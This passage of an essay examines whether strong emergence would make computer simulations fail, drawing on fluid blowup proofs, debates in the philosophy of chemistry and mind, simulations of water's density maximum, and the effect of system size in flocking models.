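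The argument is weakest on where the informants come from. Murialdo and colleagues concede that informants from outside the universe would not demonstrate strong emergence, and they don't claim to prove that the answers could arise inside it. They suggest that a sufficiently complex person or machine might simply have the ability to produce them. But such a person or machine would already be a case of strong emergence, so the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. In their account, each state of the universe results from the previous state and chance. If the right answers arose inside it, they came either from its ordinary steps, in which case they were derivable from the parts, or from chance.

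Murialdo and colleagues also grant that the parts logically entail whether the program halts. They define strong emergence more loosely than most philosophers do, as anything that no finite amount of computing inside the universe could predict. Under the usual definition, that entailment rules out strong emergence.

### What a simulation of a fluid cannot settle

Even when no algorithm can answer every question in a class, mathematicians may be able to prove the answer to one of them. Fluid flow is an example. The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluids with viscosity, or internal friction, and the Euler equations describe an ideal fluid without any. For about ninety years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow under the Navier–Stokes equations could "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as the speed, becomes infinite in a finite time.

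A much simpler equation shows why simulations could not settle this. Suppose a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y². The exact solution is y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. A computer that advances in steps of 0.1, adding 0.1 × y² each time, reaches about 6 at time 1. With steps of 0.01 it reaches about 30, and with steps of 0.001 about 190. These rising values suggest that y becomes infinite. But if the equation is changed so that y grows at a constant rate once it passes a million, the solution never becomes infinite, yet all three runs give exactly the same numbers. Finer steps would eventually distinguish the two equations, but a higher threshold would make them indistinguishable at those steps too.

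Fluid simulations have the same problem in space, because a grid cannot show anything narrower than the distance between its points. Caltech's *Pushing the Boundaries of Fluid Equations* describes how Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found strong numerical signs of a blowup in one case of the Euler equations years before Hou and Jiajie Chen announced a proof. In September 2026, another group reported a promising candidate for an Euler blowup that appeared stable in computations, but the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that a rigorous proof of its stability was still lacking.

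Proofs then settled both questions within a few months. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up under a smooth outside force. In November, Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force, and Alpöge and Buckmaster did the same for Navier–Stokes. Both of these proofs made heavy use of AI. All three proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

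Simulation still played a part in the last of them. As Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge and Buckmaster first computed an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales. They then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The proof covers infinitely many scales, which no computation could do.

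An earlier proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster, for the Euler equations with an outside force, shows what a grid would miss. In Tao's (2026) account, they add a small, rapidly varying ripple to a flow, and the larger flow amplifies it exponentially until it dominates. They then add an even finer ripple to the result, and repeat this without end. For any fixed grid spacing, the ripples become too fine to represent after finitely many rounds.

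A checked proof may leave people with little idea why the result holds. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, complains that OpenAI's proof, 616,000 lines of Lean that no one had read in full, certifies the theorem without showing anyone why it is true. But the proof settles the yes-or-no question that simulations had left open.

The answer applies to the equations, not to real water. The Euler equations leave out viscosity, which becomes important at the very smallest scales, as a researcher points out in Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems*. The Navier–Stokes equations include viscosity but treat a fluid as continuous, and real fluids consist of molecules. Long before any speed became infinite, the flow would narrow to a region smaller than a molecule, where the equations no longer apply. Here, the exact solution of the model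 has a property that the real system lacks.

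## Could a whole have powers that the laws of its parts leave out?

In the early twentieth century, the strongest candidates for strong emergence came from chemistry. Broad (1925) argued in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* that, as far as anyone knew, the only way to learn the properties of silver chloride was to study samples of it. Knowing everything about silver alone, chlorine alone and all the other compounds of either would not be enough. If that is true, a simulation built from how the elements behave elsewhere will leave something out, however accurate it is.

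Broad, a Cambridge philosopher, held that even a "mathematical archangel" who could do any calculation and see the structure of atoms couldn't predict an emergent property from the parts alone. If chemistry works like a clock, whose behavior can be predicted from its springs and wheels, the archangel could predict how silver chloride behaves without ever seeing any, but if chemistry is emergent, the archangel would have to look at a sample. Broad accepted that silver and chlorine in the right arrangement always make silver chloride. On the emergent view, though, a separate law of nature would link that arrangement to the compound's properties. He called this a "trans-ordinal" law because it connects one level with the next.

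Even in simple cases, we have to learn from experience how parts combine. Two taps that each deliver ten litres a minute may together deliver less than twenty if they share a pipe. Physicists had found a single rule for combining forces and had confirmed it in every kind of system, but Broad argued that chemists had no such rule for compounds.

They had the beginnings of one by 1927, when Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. Assuming only the electrical forces among two nuclei and two electrons, they calculated that the energy is lowest when the nuclei are a certain distance apart. Brian McLaughlin (1992) argues in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* that explanations of this kind, followed by discoveries such as the structure of DNA, brought down Broad's tradition. In his view, they left "not a scintilla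 of evidence" for emergent powers in chemistry or biology.

McLaughlin doesn't think that quantum mechanics rules out such powers. Its basic equation is

iħ dψ/dt = Hψ

where ψ is the state of the system, ħ is a constant and H represents the system's energy. Physicists have to work out separately which energies belong in H. An emergentist could write H = H_parts + H_whole, where H_whole is zero except in certain structures, such as living cells. The equation would work just as well with the extra term, but chemists have never needed one.

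If strong emergence added a term, H_whole, a simulation containing only H_parts would go wrong as soon as the structure formed. But a programmer could add H_whole if somebody discovered it and it was computable.

In *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute McLaughlin's history. They find that philosophers of the 1920s and 1930s attacked emergentism as incoherent and unscientific, and that hardly anyone used quantum mechanics against it. Several scientists thought quantum mechanics supported emergentism. In 1933, Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum theory, wrote that biologists must take the existence of life as an elementary fact that cannot be explained.

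Hilbert and Sartenaer may well be right about why people gave up emergentism, but that doesn't affect whether it is true, and they don't dispute McLaughlin's verdict on its truth. Broad was writing two years before Heitler and London's calculation, and Bohr twenty years before the structure of DNA was discovered. Both took seriously the possibility that an explanation was missing because there was none to find. This history suggests that a missing explanation is weak evidence that none exists, but it doesn't show that every remaining case will be explained.

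### Downward causation

Many later philosophers define strong emergence partly by what a whole does to its parts. In a 1994 definition that Bedau discusses, the philosopher Timothy O'Connor says that an emergent property supervenes on the properties of the parts, meaning that two objects whose parts are exactly alike cannot differ in it. No part has the property by itself, and it is more than an arrangement of the parts. It also directly influences how the parts behave, which philosophers call downward causation. A glider in the Game of Life does not qualify, because it is just an arrangement of cells, and each cell follows Conway's rule whether or not it belongs to a glider.

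Bedau finds this kind of causation "uncomfortably like magic" because the new power cannot come from adding up the powers of the parts, which leaves its source unclear. An emergentist can answer that it comes from a basic law, and that basic laws never have a further explanation. This seems a fair answer, although it makes each emergent power one more thing that nobody can explain.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that emergent properties seem to be redundant as causes. Suppose a pattern of brain activity gives rise to an emergent property, which then helps to move an arm. The brain activity is enough to produce the property, so it is also enough to produce the movement. Yates, in *Emergence, Downwards Causation and the Completeness of Physics*, replies that the brain activity is enough only because an extra law links it to the emergent property. In a world with the same brain activity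 and physics but without that law, the arm would not move in the same way. A simulation containing only physics would be like that world, so it could start from exactly the right brain activity and still get the movement wrong.

Yates acknowledges that this reply works only if the laws of nature are something over and above the properties they govern. Some philosophers hold instead that a property's powers are part of what it is. On that view, the brain activity would already have the supposedly new power. Yates also argues that downward causation need not break any law of physics, because those laws describe what physical forces do without ruling out further forces.

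Bedau also objects that strong emergence has no use in science. As evidence that it does, O'Connor cited Michael Polanyi's proposals about embryonic cells and Roger Sperry's about consciousness. Bedau observed in 1997 that philosophers kept citing the same papers by Polanyi and Sperry, most of them about twenty-five years old. This reliance on old papers is a good reason for modellers not to assume strong emergence, but only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

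In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers thinks there is "exactly one clear case" of strong emergence, consciousness. A system is conscious if it feels like something to be that system, and Chalmers argues that such feelings cannot be deduced from physical facts, however many we have. Closer To Truth quotes his proposal that further basic laws, which he calls psychophysical laws, connect physical processes with experience. Broad had made much the same point about ammonia. Even if all of chemistry were mechanistic, the archangel could predict what the gas does to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it, but not what it smells like.

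The argument works only if being unable to deduce an experience shows that the experience is something extra. Many philosophers think it shows only that we have two very different ways of thinking about the same brain process. Chalmers's view doesn't require downward causation. If experience accompanies brain activity without affecting it, a simulation of the physics would reproduce every word and movement, so no measurement of behaviour could reveal that anything was missing.

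### Solids, liquids and the limits of quantum mechanics

The physicist Drossel (2019) argues in *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* that strong emergence is common in ordinary matter. She counts a property as strongly emergent if explaining it requires assumptions from outside the theory of the parts. For a solid, that theory is the quantum mechanics of about 10²³ nuclei and electrons, and she finds that physicists always add assumptions to it. When they calculate how a crystal vibrates, for example, they usually start by giving each nucleus a definite position, as in classical physics, although the quantum equations also allow it to be in several places at once.

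Drossel quotes the Nobel laureate Anthony Leggett on Ohm's law, the rule that the current through a wire is proportional to the voltage. Leggett says that nobody has come close to deriving it from microscopic principles without extra assumptions, and that people would not have thought of most of these assumptions unless they already knew the answer. Physicists have also "proved" the law quite generally, and then found that it fails in superconductors.

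All this is good evidence about how physicists work, but it doesn't show that solids do anything quantum mechanics leaves out. An assumption can be a shortcut to a result that the full calculation would also give. Drossel answers that the full calculation will always be too big for any computer, so she regards belief in complete reduction as metaphysical. But in that case, we also can't know that the calculation would give the wrong answer.

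Drossel also points out that many large-scale properties hardly depend on microscopic details, and infers that the real causes operate at the large scale. Rizi discusses the same kind of behaviour in magnets but concludes more mildly that the large-scale laws are new but "fully compatible with" the underlying dynamics. Israeli and Goldenfeld's experiments with automata support the milder view. The blocks in rule 146 follow rule 128 exactly, whatever the texture between them, yet rule 146 determines each of their steps. A similar answer applies to Drossel's examples of systems that depend on their surroundings. A pan of water forms rolling currents only if it is heated from below, but the heat is what Bedau calls an external condition, and a simulation can include it.

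Her best argument concerns measurement. According to the quantum equations, a measuring device's pointer ends up in several positions at once, but people only ever see it in one. Leggett concludes that quantum mechanics must break down somewhere between the atom and human consciousness, and Drossel agrees that it is valid only within limits. If they are right, a simulation using today's quantum equations would leave out something real.

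Even then, the missing law might be about the parts. In 1986, Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed that every particle has about a one in 10¹⁶ chance each second of suddenly taking up a definite position. A single particle would typically go undisturbed for 300 million years. In an object of 10²³ particles, these events would happen ten million times a second, and one is enough to fix the position of the whole object. On this theory, the pointer's definite position follows from a law about single particles. Drossel and the cosmologist George Ellis have proposed instead that the larger surroundings cause the change, which would be much closer to strong emergence.

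Other physicists keep the equations as they are and accept that every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Drossel rejects this because she thinks science should describe a single history that doesn't depend on the observer. Experiments have not yet found a case where the equations fail. In 2019, a group in Vienna showed that molecules of about 2,000 atoms can still be in more than one place at once.

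### Can a program produce a new law?

Boschetti and Gray's *A Turing test for emergence* compares running a program to proving a theorem. Pythagoras's theorem is useful, but it was already implicit in Euclid's axioms. Similarly, a program only transforms its input according to its rules, so any law in its output must already be implicit in its code. Boschetti and Gray conclude that if nature does contain genuinely new causal laws at higher levels, those laws must arise through processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

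Boschetti and Gray distinguish three grades of emergence by how much control the whole makes possible. In pattern formation, which they say includes gliders, an observer sees a pattern that does nothing by itself. In intrinsic emergence, the parts respond to a feature of the whole, as traders respond to a market price their own trading produces. In causal emergence, one can control the whole without dealing with its parts. For example, when someone asks a friend to play some music, the friend's cells do all the work, but nobody has to instruct them. Boschetti and Gray believe that simulations can produce patterns and perhaps intrinsic emergence, but not causal emergence.

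The premise that a simulation's behaviour is implicit in its code is true if "implicit" means "follows from the code". But then it also applies to weakly emergent behaviour, which simulations can reproduce. Concluding that a simulation leaves something out requires assuming that some natural wholes obey laws that don't follow from the laws of their parts, which is the claim in dispute.

The example of Jim doesn't supply the missing evidence, because his response to a request may follow from the physics of his cells. Boschetti and Gray admit that we can't yet tell. They also seem to apply different standards to Jim and the gliders. One could affect a glider by adding living cells in its path, without changing Conway's rule, yet they argue that one would have to rewrite the program. Speaking to Jim changes his parts too, since sound waves move his eardrums. One could build a version of Dennett's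 chess-playing pattern that received its opponent's moves as streams of gliders. The opponent could then play against it without thinking about cells, which is the kind of control that Boschetti and Gray call causal emergence.

Because causal control is hard to define, Boschetti and Gray propose judging it by appearances. In Alan Turing's test for intelligence, a person talks with another party without knowing whether it is a human or a machine. In Boschetti and Gray's version, a person tries to tell a causally emergent process, such as another human being, from a computer program. If the person can't, Boschetti and Gray say we should accept that the program shows causal emergence too. They intend the test as a way of thinking about the problem rather than as a real experiment, and they call their view of simulations a conjecture that nobody can prove.

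Boschetti and Gray supported their conjecture by pointing out that programs had made little progress on Turing's original test. That is no longer true. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which people held five-minute text conversations with a human and a program at the same time. When the program was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, instructed to play a particular character, people picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. By Boschetti and Gray's standard, this result counts against their conjecture. Five minutes of conversation may be a poor test of causal power, but if so, the earlier failures were also poor evidence for the conjecture.

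### Two claims about life

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued in *Life Itself* (1991) that no computable model can capture everything about an organism, because everything that does the making in an organism is itself made inside it. Enzymes, for example, drive the chemistry of a cell but wear out, so the cell has to make new ones, which takes further enzymes that wear out too. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation". He thought that no machine is closed in this way, because something outside the machine always has to supply at least one of its working parts.

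Other researchers have published computable examples of such closure. In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed it in the lambda calculus, a mathematical language for computable functions in which a function can take itself as input. This circularity is possible because a program is also a piece of text, as in Turing's proof, so one program can produce another, or even itself. For example, a program f that ignores its input and prints its own text satisfies f(f) = f, and programmers do write such programs.

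In 2010, Gabriel Piedrafita and colleagues simulated a small chemical system closer to what Rosen had in mind. The system made its own two catalysts, both of which decayed steadily. It settled into a steady state, and when the researchers removed one catalyst completely, the system made it again and returned to the same state.

These examples show that closure doesn't imply uncomputability, but they don't prove that every feature of life is computable. Mossio and colleagues suggest that a richer definition of life might create obstacles to computing it. Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie has defended the original proof, but anyone who accepts it has to explain why these models don't count as closed.

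Stuart Kauffman and Andrea Roli argue in *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021) that nobody can list in advance all the functions that living things might evolve. They compare this to listing the uses of a screwdriver, which can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Kauffman often uses the example of the swim bladder, which keeps a fish at a steady depth and which he traces back to the lungs of earlier fish. Before it evolved, nobody studying those lungs would have listed depth control among their functions. Kauffman and Roli conclude that nobody can use a mathematical theory based on a fixed set of possibilities to deduce how life will evolve.

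Kauffman and Roli's argument is a serious problem for a model whose variables are functions, because such a model can't produce a function its makers left out. It is much less of a problem for a model of the parts. Conway's rule doesn't mention gliders or logic gates, but both appear when it runs. A sufficiently detailed simulation of fish, water and mutations, with no variable for depth control, could produce an air-filled sac that held a fish at a steady depth, although an observer would have to notice what the sac was doing. The argument therefore counts against listing the functions, but not against the claim that they follow from the parts.

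### What would count as evidence

If a whole has its own power to move matter, its parts should depart from the laws they obey outside it. For example, a sodium ion that obeys the usual laws in a beaker of salt water might, inside a neuron, take a path that its collisions and the surrounding electric field couldn't explain. This would be evidence for strong emergence, but only once investigators had ruled out ordinary interactions they might have missed.

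The likeliest ordinary explanations for the sodium ion's odd behaviour would be an unseen influence or an error in a general law. Astronomers have met both. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from its predicted path because of the pull of an unseen planet, Neptune. Mercury also strayed, but this time the law of gravity needed correcting for all bodies. To make a case for strong emergence, investigators would have to account for every known force and show that the ion's odd behaviour appeared whenever the ion was part of the right structure and disappeared when the same materials were rearranged.

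Few wholes have been tested as strictly as the hydrogen molecule, but none of those tests supports strong emergence. In 1968, Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated how much energy it takes to pull a hydrogen molecule apart. Their answer was about one part in ten thousand higher than the measured value. The spectroscopist Gerhard Herzberg repeated the measurement with better equipment, and in 1970 he reported a new value that agreed with the calculation. Any extra force belonging to the molecule as a whole would have to be too small for this comparison to detect.

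But a hydrogen molecule has only four particles, and nobody can make this kind of comparison for a living cell or a brain. Yates points out that we can learn little about one kind of property from evidence that a very different kind is not emergent. The physiologist Max Rubner did test a whole animal in the 1890s, and found that the heat a dog gave off matched the energy in its food to within about one per cent. That rules out a vital force that adds much energy to the body, but not one that only redirects energy already there.

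Broad noticed that one can attribute a compound's surprising behaviour either to a new law about the whole or to "latent" powers of the elements, which appear only when the elements combine. He thought the choice made no practical difference. On either description, a simulation built from studies of the parts will be wrong if modellers cannot learn the law from smaller or simpler systems.

A failed simulation is much weaker evidence, because its output can be wrong even if every part of the real system obeys the same laws it obeys elsewhere. The program may have left out an interaction, started from the wrong conditions, or been too small or too crude. For example, Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, when he found that mercury loses all electrical resistance if it is cold enough. Nobody could explain this from the behaviour of electrons until 1957, when John Bardeen,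 Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer showed that vibrations of the metal's atoms create a slight attraction between electrons, which lets them move in pairs without resistance. A simulation without that attraction would have failed to produce this kind of superconductivity, even though the electrons in the metal were following the ordinary laws of physics.

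## How accurate and how large must a model be before the property appears?

How accurate and how large a model must be depends on the property. A model of a superconductor won't reproduce superconductivity if it leaves out a weak attraction between electrons, but a model can reproduce some properties of magnets and fluids correctly even if it is wrong about almost everything else.

That model is the Ising lattice, the grid of two-valued spins in which Gu and colleagues hid their computations. In its plainest form there is no outside field, and two neighbouring spins have slightly less energy when they match. At low temperatures most spins match, so one state outnumbers the other and the lattice is magnetised. Heat flips spins at random, and at a critical temperature T_c the magnetisation disappears. Just below that temperature, the magnetisation m follows the rule

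m ∝ (T_c − T)^β

where β is called a critical exponent. In a three-dimensional lattice β is about 0.326, so each halving of the distance to T_c reduces the magnetisation by about a fifth.

Fluids have a critical temperature too. If you heat water in a strong sealed vessel, the liquid gets less dense and the steam above it gets denser, until at 374 °C the two are identical. Just below that temperature, the difference in density shrinks by the same rule, with the same exponent. In 1945, Edward Guggenheim compared eight substances, including neon, oxygen and methane, and found an exponent of about a third for all of them. In 1962, Peter Heller and George Benedek measured 0.335 for the magnetic order in crystals of manganese fluoride. Physicists call this agreement between systems with different parts universality.

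Kenneth Wilson explained in 1971 why different systems can share the same critical exponent. Near the critical temperature, the regions of matching spins become far larger than the distance between two spins. Wilson's method replaces each block of spins with a single coarse spin, works out how the coarse spins interact, and repeats the process, much as Israeli and Goldenfeld later did with cellular automata. Most details of the original interactions fade with each repetition, so systems made of different parts end up with the same description. The exponent β depends on only a few things, such as the number of dimensions, the range of the forces and the number of directions in which a spin can point. On a flat lattice, β is 1/8.

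A crude model of the parts is therefore enough to predict the critical exponent, but not much else. It can't predict the critical temperature, which is 374 °C for water and 17 °C for xenon. The Ising lattice correctly describes how water and steam become alike at 374 °C, but it doesn't predict that water is densest at 4 °C.

### Water without its weakest forces

Most liquids shrink steadily as they cool. Water is densest at about 4 °C, expands slightly as it cools further, and expands much more when it freezes, which is why ice floats and lakes freeze from the top. The strongest forces between water molecules are hydrogen bonds, which are strongly directional attractions between the oxygen atom of one molecule and a hydrogen atom of another. Van der Waals forces are much weaker and attract in every direction. Morawietz, Singraber and colleagues (2016), in *How van der Waals interactions determine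 the unique properties of water*, simulated water with and without van der Waals forces to find out what they contribute.

Nobody can solve the quantum equations exactly for a liquid, so Morawietz and colleagues used two standard approximations, known as RPBE and BLYP, that do not describe van der Waals forces. Because even these were too slow for long runs, the researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the approximations' energies and forces, and ran the simulations with the networks. They made one version of each model without van der Waals forces and one with a correction that added them.

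Without the correction, the simulated water was 20 to 40 per cent less dense than real water. It had no density maximum, and the ice was denser than the liquid. With the correction, both models had a density maximum, ice floated, and the density was within 5 to 10 per cent of the true value.

In the RPBE model without van der Waals forces, ice melted within 10 K of the right temperature, but the liquid had no density maximum at any temperature the researchers tried. Researchers who checked only the melting point could easily have missed this error.

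Water is densest at 4 °C because cooling has two opposing effects. Hydrogen bonds hold about four close neighbours around each molecule, and a second shell of molecules lies further out. In warm water, some molecules from the second shell move into the space between the shells. Cooling strengthens the hydrogen bonds, which pull the four neighbours closer and make the water denser. It also causes the molecules between the shells to return to the second shell, which makes the water less dense. The first effect is larger above 4 °C, and the second is larger below it.

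The two uncorrected models distorted this competition in opposite ways. In BLYP, the hydrogen bonds were so stiff that molecules from the second shell could not enter the gaps even in warm water, so cooling had few molecules to drive out. In RPBE, the bonds were so loose that both shells moved inward on cooling, and the density changed with temperature almost ten times as fast as in real water.

The correction loosened the bonds in BLYP and tightened them in RPBE. Its formula differs between the two, so it may compensate for other faults in each approximation as well as supply the missing force. But Morawietz and colleagues cite simulations with a much simpler water model, in which truncating the weak attraction lowered the density by 15 per cent and removed its maximum. That makes it more likely that the maximum depends on the force itself.

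In *Understanding the Density Maximum of Water with Machine Learned Potentials*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about van der Waals forces using a more advanced approximation, but they revised the mechanism. In the traditional account, which John Bernal and Ralph Fowler proposed in 1933, warming breaks hydrogen bonds and so turns an open, ice-like structure into a more compact one. Song and colleagues found that molecules with broken bonds take up more room. Most of the increase in density occurs around molecules that keep all four of their bonds, as more distant molecules fall into the gaps. The gaps fill quickly at first and then more slowly, until ordinary expansion outweighs the filling. Van der Waals forces hold the fallen molecules in place, and without these forces the density maximum disappears.

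In Song and colleagues' model, water is densest 1.5 K above its melting point, compared with about 4 K in nature, but the ice melts at 314 K (41 °C). An earlier model, from *Ab initio thermodynamics of liquid and solid water* (Cheng, Engel and colleagues, 2018), has its density maximum at almost exactly the right temperature, 3.98 °C. Its ice melts at 267 K, though, so the maximum is about 10 K above the melting point. According to Song and colleagues, the corrected BLYP model has its maximum below the melting point, where water is liquid only if supercooled. A lake of that water would not have the layer of dense water above freezing that lets fish survive the winter.

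All three models have a density maximum, so one has to ask how closely each reproduces that of real water, and whether that is close enough for the intended use. Accuracy on one property is also weak evidence of accuracy on another. Real water has a dielectric constant, a measure of how much it weakens an electric field, of 78. Morawietz and colleagues' corrected models have the density maximum, but their dielectric constants are 106 and 95.

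### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

A very small error in the energy of each molecule can change the behaviour of the whole. Ordinary ice has hexagonal crystals, which give snowflakes their six-fold symmetry, but water can also form cubic ice. Cheng and colleagues found that cubic ice was the more stable form in their simulations when they treated the atomic nuclei as classical particles. Including the quantum motion of the nuclei added about 0.2 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per molecule to the stability of hexagonal ice, which was enough to make it the more stable form, as it is in reality. Melting ice takes about 62 meV per molecule, some 300 times as much.

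Cheng and colleagues' uncertainty was also about 0.2 meV, so the result is not secure. Even that precision required correcting their neural networks with direct quantum calculations. Two networks trained on the same kind of data could give different answers for which ice was more stable, and their estimates of the energy difference could be as much as 1 meV apart.

Such a small energy difference matters because it has the same sign for every molecule. In a crystal of a million molecules, 0.2 meV per molecule adds up to 200 eV, thousands of times a single molecule's typical thermal energy. If the sign were random for each molecule, most of the differences would cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.2 eV.

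Suppose that each of N parts has an error of +1 or −1, independently and with equal chances. The square of the total error is the sum of the squared errors plus the products of each error with every other. Every square is 1, so the squares add up to N. The products are +1 as often as −1, so on average they add nothing. The typical total error is therefore √N, which is 1,000 for a million parts. If every error is +1 instead, the total is 1,000,000.

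The error in modeling each part of a system usually has a random component and a component shared by all the parts. In a system with a million parts, a shared error a thousandth as large as the random one contributes as much to the total error. With a trillion parts, a millionth is enough. A smaller shared error can therefore dominate in a larger system, whether the parts are simulated neurons or molecules.

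Leaving out a force that always attracts removes some attraction between every pair of molecules, so the errors add up rather than cancel. This helps explain how such weak forces could change water's density by 20 per cent or more. Modellers often leave out distant forces on purpose. As Omranpour, Montero De Hijes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Atomistic Simulations of Water and Aqueous Systems with Machine Learning Potentials*, many neural-network models ignore everything more than 5 to 10 ångströms from an atom, about two to four times the distance between neighbouring water molecules. This is harmless if the neglected forces largely cancel, but long-range electrical forces matter in many solutions.

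One-sided errors can cancel too, if the property is a difference between two quantities that share the error. Water's density falls by only about 0.013 per cent between 4 °C and 0 °C. Morawietz and colleagues' corrected models show this kind of fall even though their densities are wrong by 5 to 10 per cent. An error that lowers the density equally at every temperature doesn't change the temperature at which density peaks. But the model must correctly represent how the competing effects change with temperature.

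This arithmetic assumes that one part's error doesn't affect another's. If the parts interact strongly, the system may correct a single error, or the error may spread, as it does when one cell is removed from the R pentomino.

### A flock that needs a bigger box

The number of parts in a simulation can matter as much as the forces between them, and the number needed also depends on the property. Cheng and colleagues found that 64 simulated water molecules gave the same density as about 2,000. But earlier researchers estimated a melting point of 411 K from simulations of 192 molecules that covered 15 trillionths of a second and used BLYP without van der Waals forces. Morawietz and colleagues used the same approximation in much larger simulations and got a figure roughly 90 K lower. They attribute the difference to the earlier simulations' small size, short duration and fixed density.

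Physicists have argued longest about size in connection with a model of flocking. Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published it in 1995. It consists of N points, or "birds", that all move at the same constant speed in a square box. The box's opposite edges are joined, so a bird that leaves on the right comes back on the left. At each step, every bird takes the average heading of all the birds within a fixed distance, including itself, and makes a random error:

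new heading = average heading + ηξ

Here ξ is a random angle between −180° and 180°, and η is the strength of the noise, from 0 to 1. The measure of order, φ, is the length of the average heading, with each bird's heading treated as an arrow of length 1. It is 1 if all the birds fly the same way. If N birds fly in random directions, the arrows partly cancel, as independent errors do, and φ is about 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 birds.

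Vicsek's group found that φ rose smoothly from near zero as they reduced the noise. In simulations of up to 100,000 birds, they measured a critical exponent of about 0.42. This suggested that flocks might form their own universality class, in which case the simple rule could give the right exponent for real flocks too.

In 2004, Grégoire and Chaté reported in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion* that the smooth onset was due to the size of the box. In larger boxes φ jumped, and near the critical noise level the birds were either disordered or clearly ordered, with hardly anything in between. In a box 1,024 times as wide as the distance over which birds interact, the ordered birds formed dense bands that travelled through a sparse, disordered background, although the rule contains no instruction to form bands.

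Ginelli (2016), in *The Physics of the Vicsek Model*, describes the feedback that produces the bands. Where birds are crowded, each has more neighbours to align with, so order appears there first. Birds that move together can then gather into still denser patches. This process starts with gentle variations in density over long distances, which don't fit in a small simulation box. In such a box the birds still align, but they don't form bands, and the onset of order looks smooth.

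Chaté, Ginelli and colleagues (2007), in *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion*, measured how large the box had to be for the jump to appear. At the density Vicsek's group had used and a speed of 0.5 per step, it appeared at a width of about 128, the largest Vicsek's group had tried. It appeared in much smaller boxes if the birds misjudged their neighbours' headings instead of making an error in their own. The type of noise therefore greatly affects how many birds one needs to simulate to see the behaviour of a very large flock, but not the behaviour itself.

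Vicsek's group objected that the onset was still smooth for slow birds. According to Chaté and colleagues, the group had lowered the speed while keeping the noise and density fixed, and took the resulting change in how the birds spread out as a sign of a smooth onset. Chaté and colleagues replied that at this noise level, lowering the speed simply takes the flock out of the ordered state. They found an abrupt onset at speeds down to 0.05, but testing even slower birds would have needed more computing power than they had.

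Aldana, Larralde and Vázquez (2009), in *On the Emergence of Collective Order in Swarming Systems*, doubted that the onset was abrupt. They had seen a smooth onset with 131,044 simulated birds at a speed of 0.03, and suspected that the jump came from joining the edges of the box. They noted that near a smooth onset, a change in one fish's heading can influence fish throughout the school, which might help them respond to a predator as a group. Near an abrupt onset, such influence usually reaches only a limited distance.

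Aldana and colleagues' birds were in a box only 181 wide. Grégoire and Chaté had used almost exactly as many birds, 131,072, but in a box 1,024 wide, so their density was far lower. Chaté and colleagues had found that slow speeds and high densities both increase the box width at which this kind of flock shows its jump. We would therefore expect a smooth curve at a width of 181 whether or not the onset is abrupt.

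Ginelli addresses the joined edges by citing simulations in boxes with walls that obstruct the bands. The bands still form in the middle and break up when they reach the walls. In 2016 Ginelli described a general consensus that the onset is abrupt, based partly on equations for large flocks that explain why bands must form. Biologists have seen similar bands in the laboratory, among protein filaments that molecular motors push along a surface.

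If the consensus is right, Gabriel Baglietto and Ezequiel Albano reached the wrong conclusion despite careful work. They studied slow flocks by two independent methods, and their exponents agreed with each other and with a relation that holds for smooth transitions. Such checks are normally good evidence, but they only compare results from the system sizes that someone has simulated.

### Millions of birds, and still too few

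Real starlings seem to respond to a roughly fixed number of neighbours, however far away these are. Some models therefore drop the fixed distance. In one, a bird's territory is all the points closer to it than to any other bird, and each bird aligns with those whose territories touch its own. Crowding doesn't give a bird more neighbours in this model, so the feedback appears to be missing. In 2016 Ginelli described the onset in such flocks as smooth and without bands.

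Martin, Spera and colleagues (2024), in *Fluctuation-Induced First Order Transition to Collective Motion*, argued that this was wrong. Earlier theories had averaged out the random fluctuations in the flock. When Martin and colleagues put these back, the tendency to align depended slightly on density after all, so a weak form of the feedback returned. For a simpler, related model, they estimated the smallest box length in which bands can form near the onset:

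L* ≈ 4π√(2γ) / (ρ₀|α′|)

Here ρ₀ is the average density, γ is a constant that limits how strong the order becomes, and α′ measures how much the tendency to align depends on density. Halving α′ doubles the required box length, so a two-dimensional flock needs four times as many birds. With great effort, Martin and colleagues produced a band in a version where birds can face only left or right. They found none in the version with Vicsek's rule, and concluded that a band would probably appear there only in an enormous flock.

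Later that year, Packard and Sussman (2024), in *Banded phases in topological flocks*, found a band. They simulated 1.28 million birds with a time step of 0.005 instead of the usual 1. The band was hard to see in fine detail, so they had to average the density and headings over large squares. They saw no bands with the usual time step, and it is not clear whether a larger flock would form them. *Reentrant phase behavior in binary topological flocks with nonreciprocal alignment* (2024) still called the nature of the onset "elusive".

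In *Spatially patterned phases in a reaction-time-symmetry-broken model of flocking* (2025), a different kind of pattern needed simulations about ten times larger when birds chose their neighbours by distance than in the model with territories, so the model with territories doesn't always need the larger flock.

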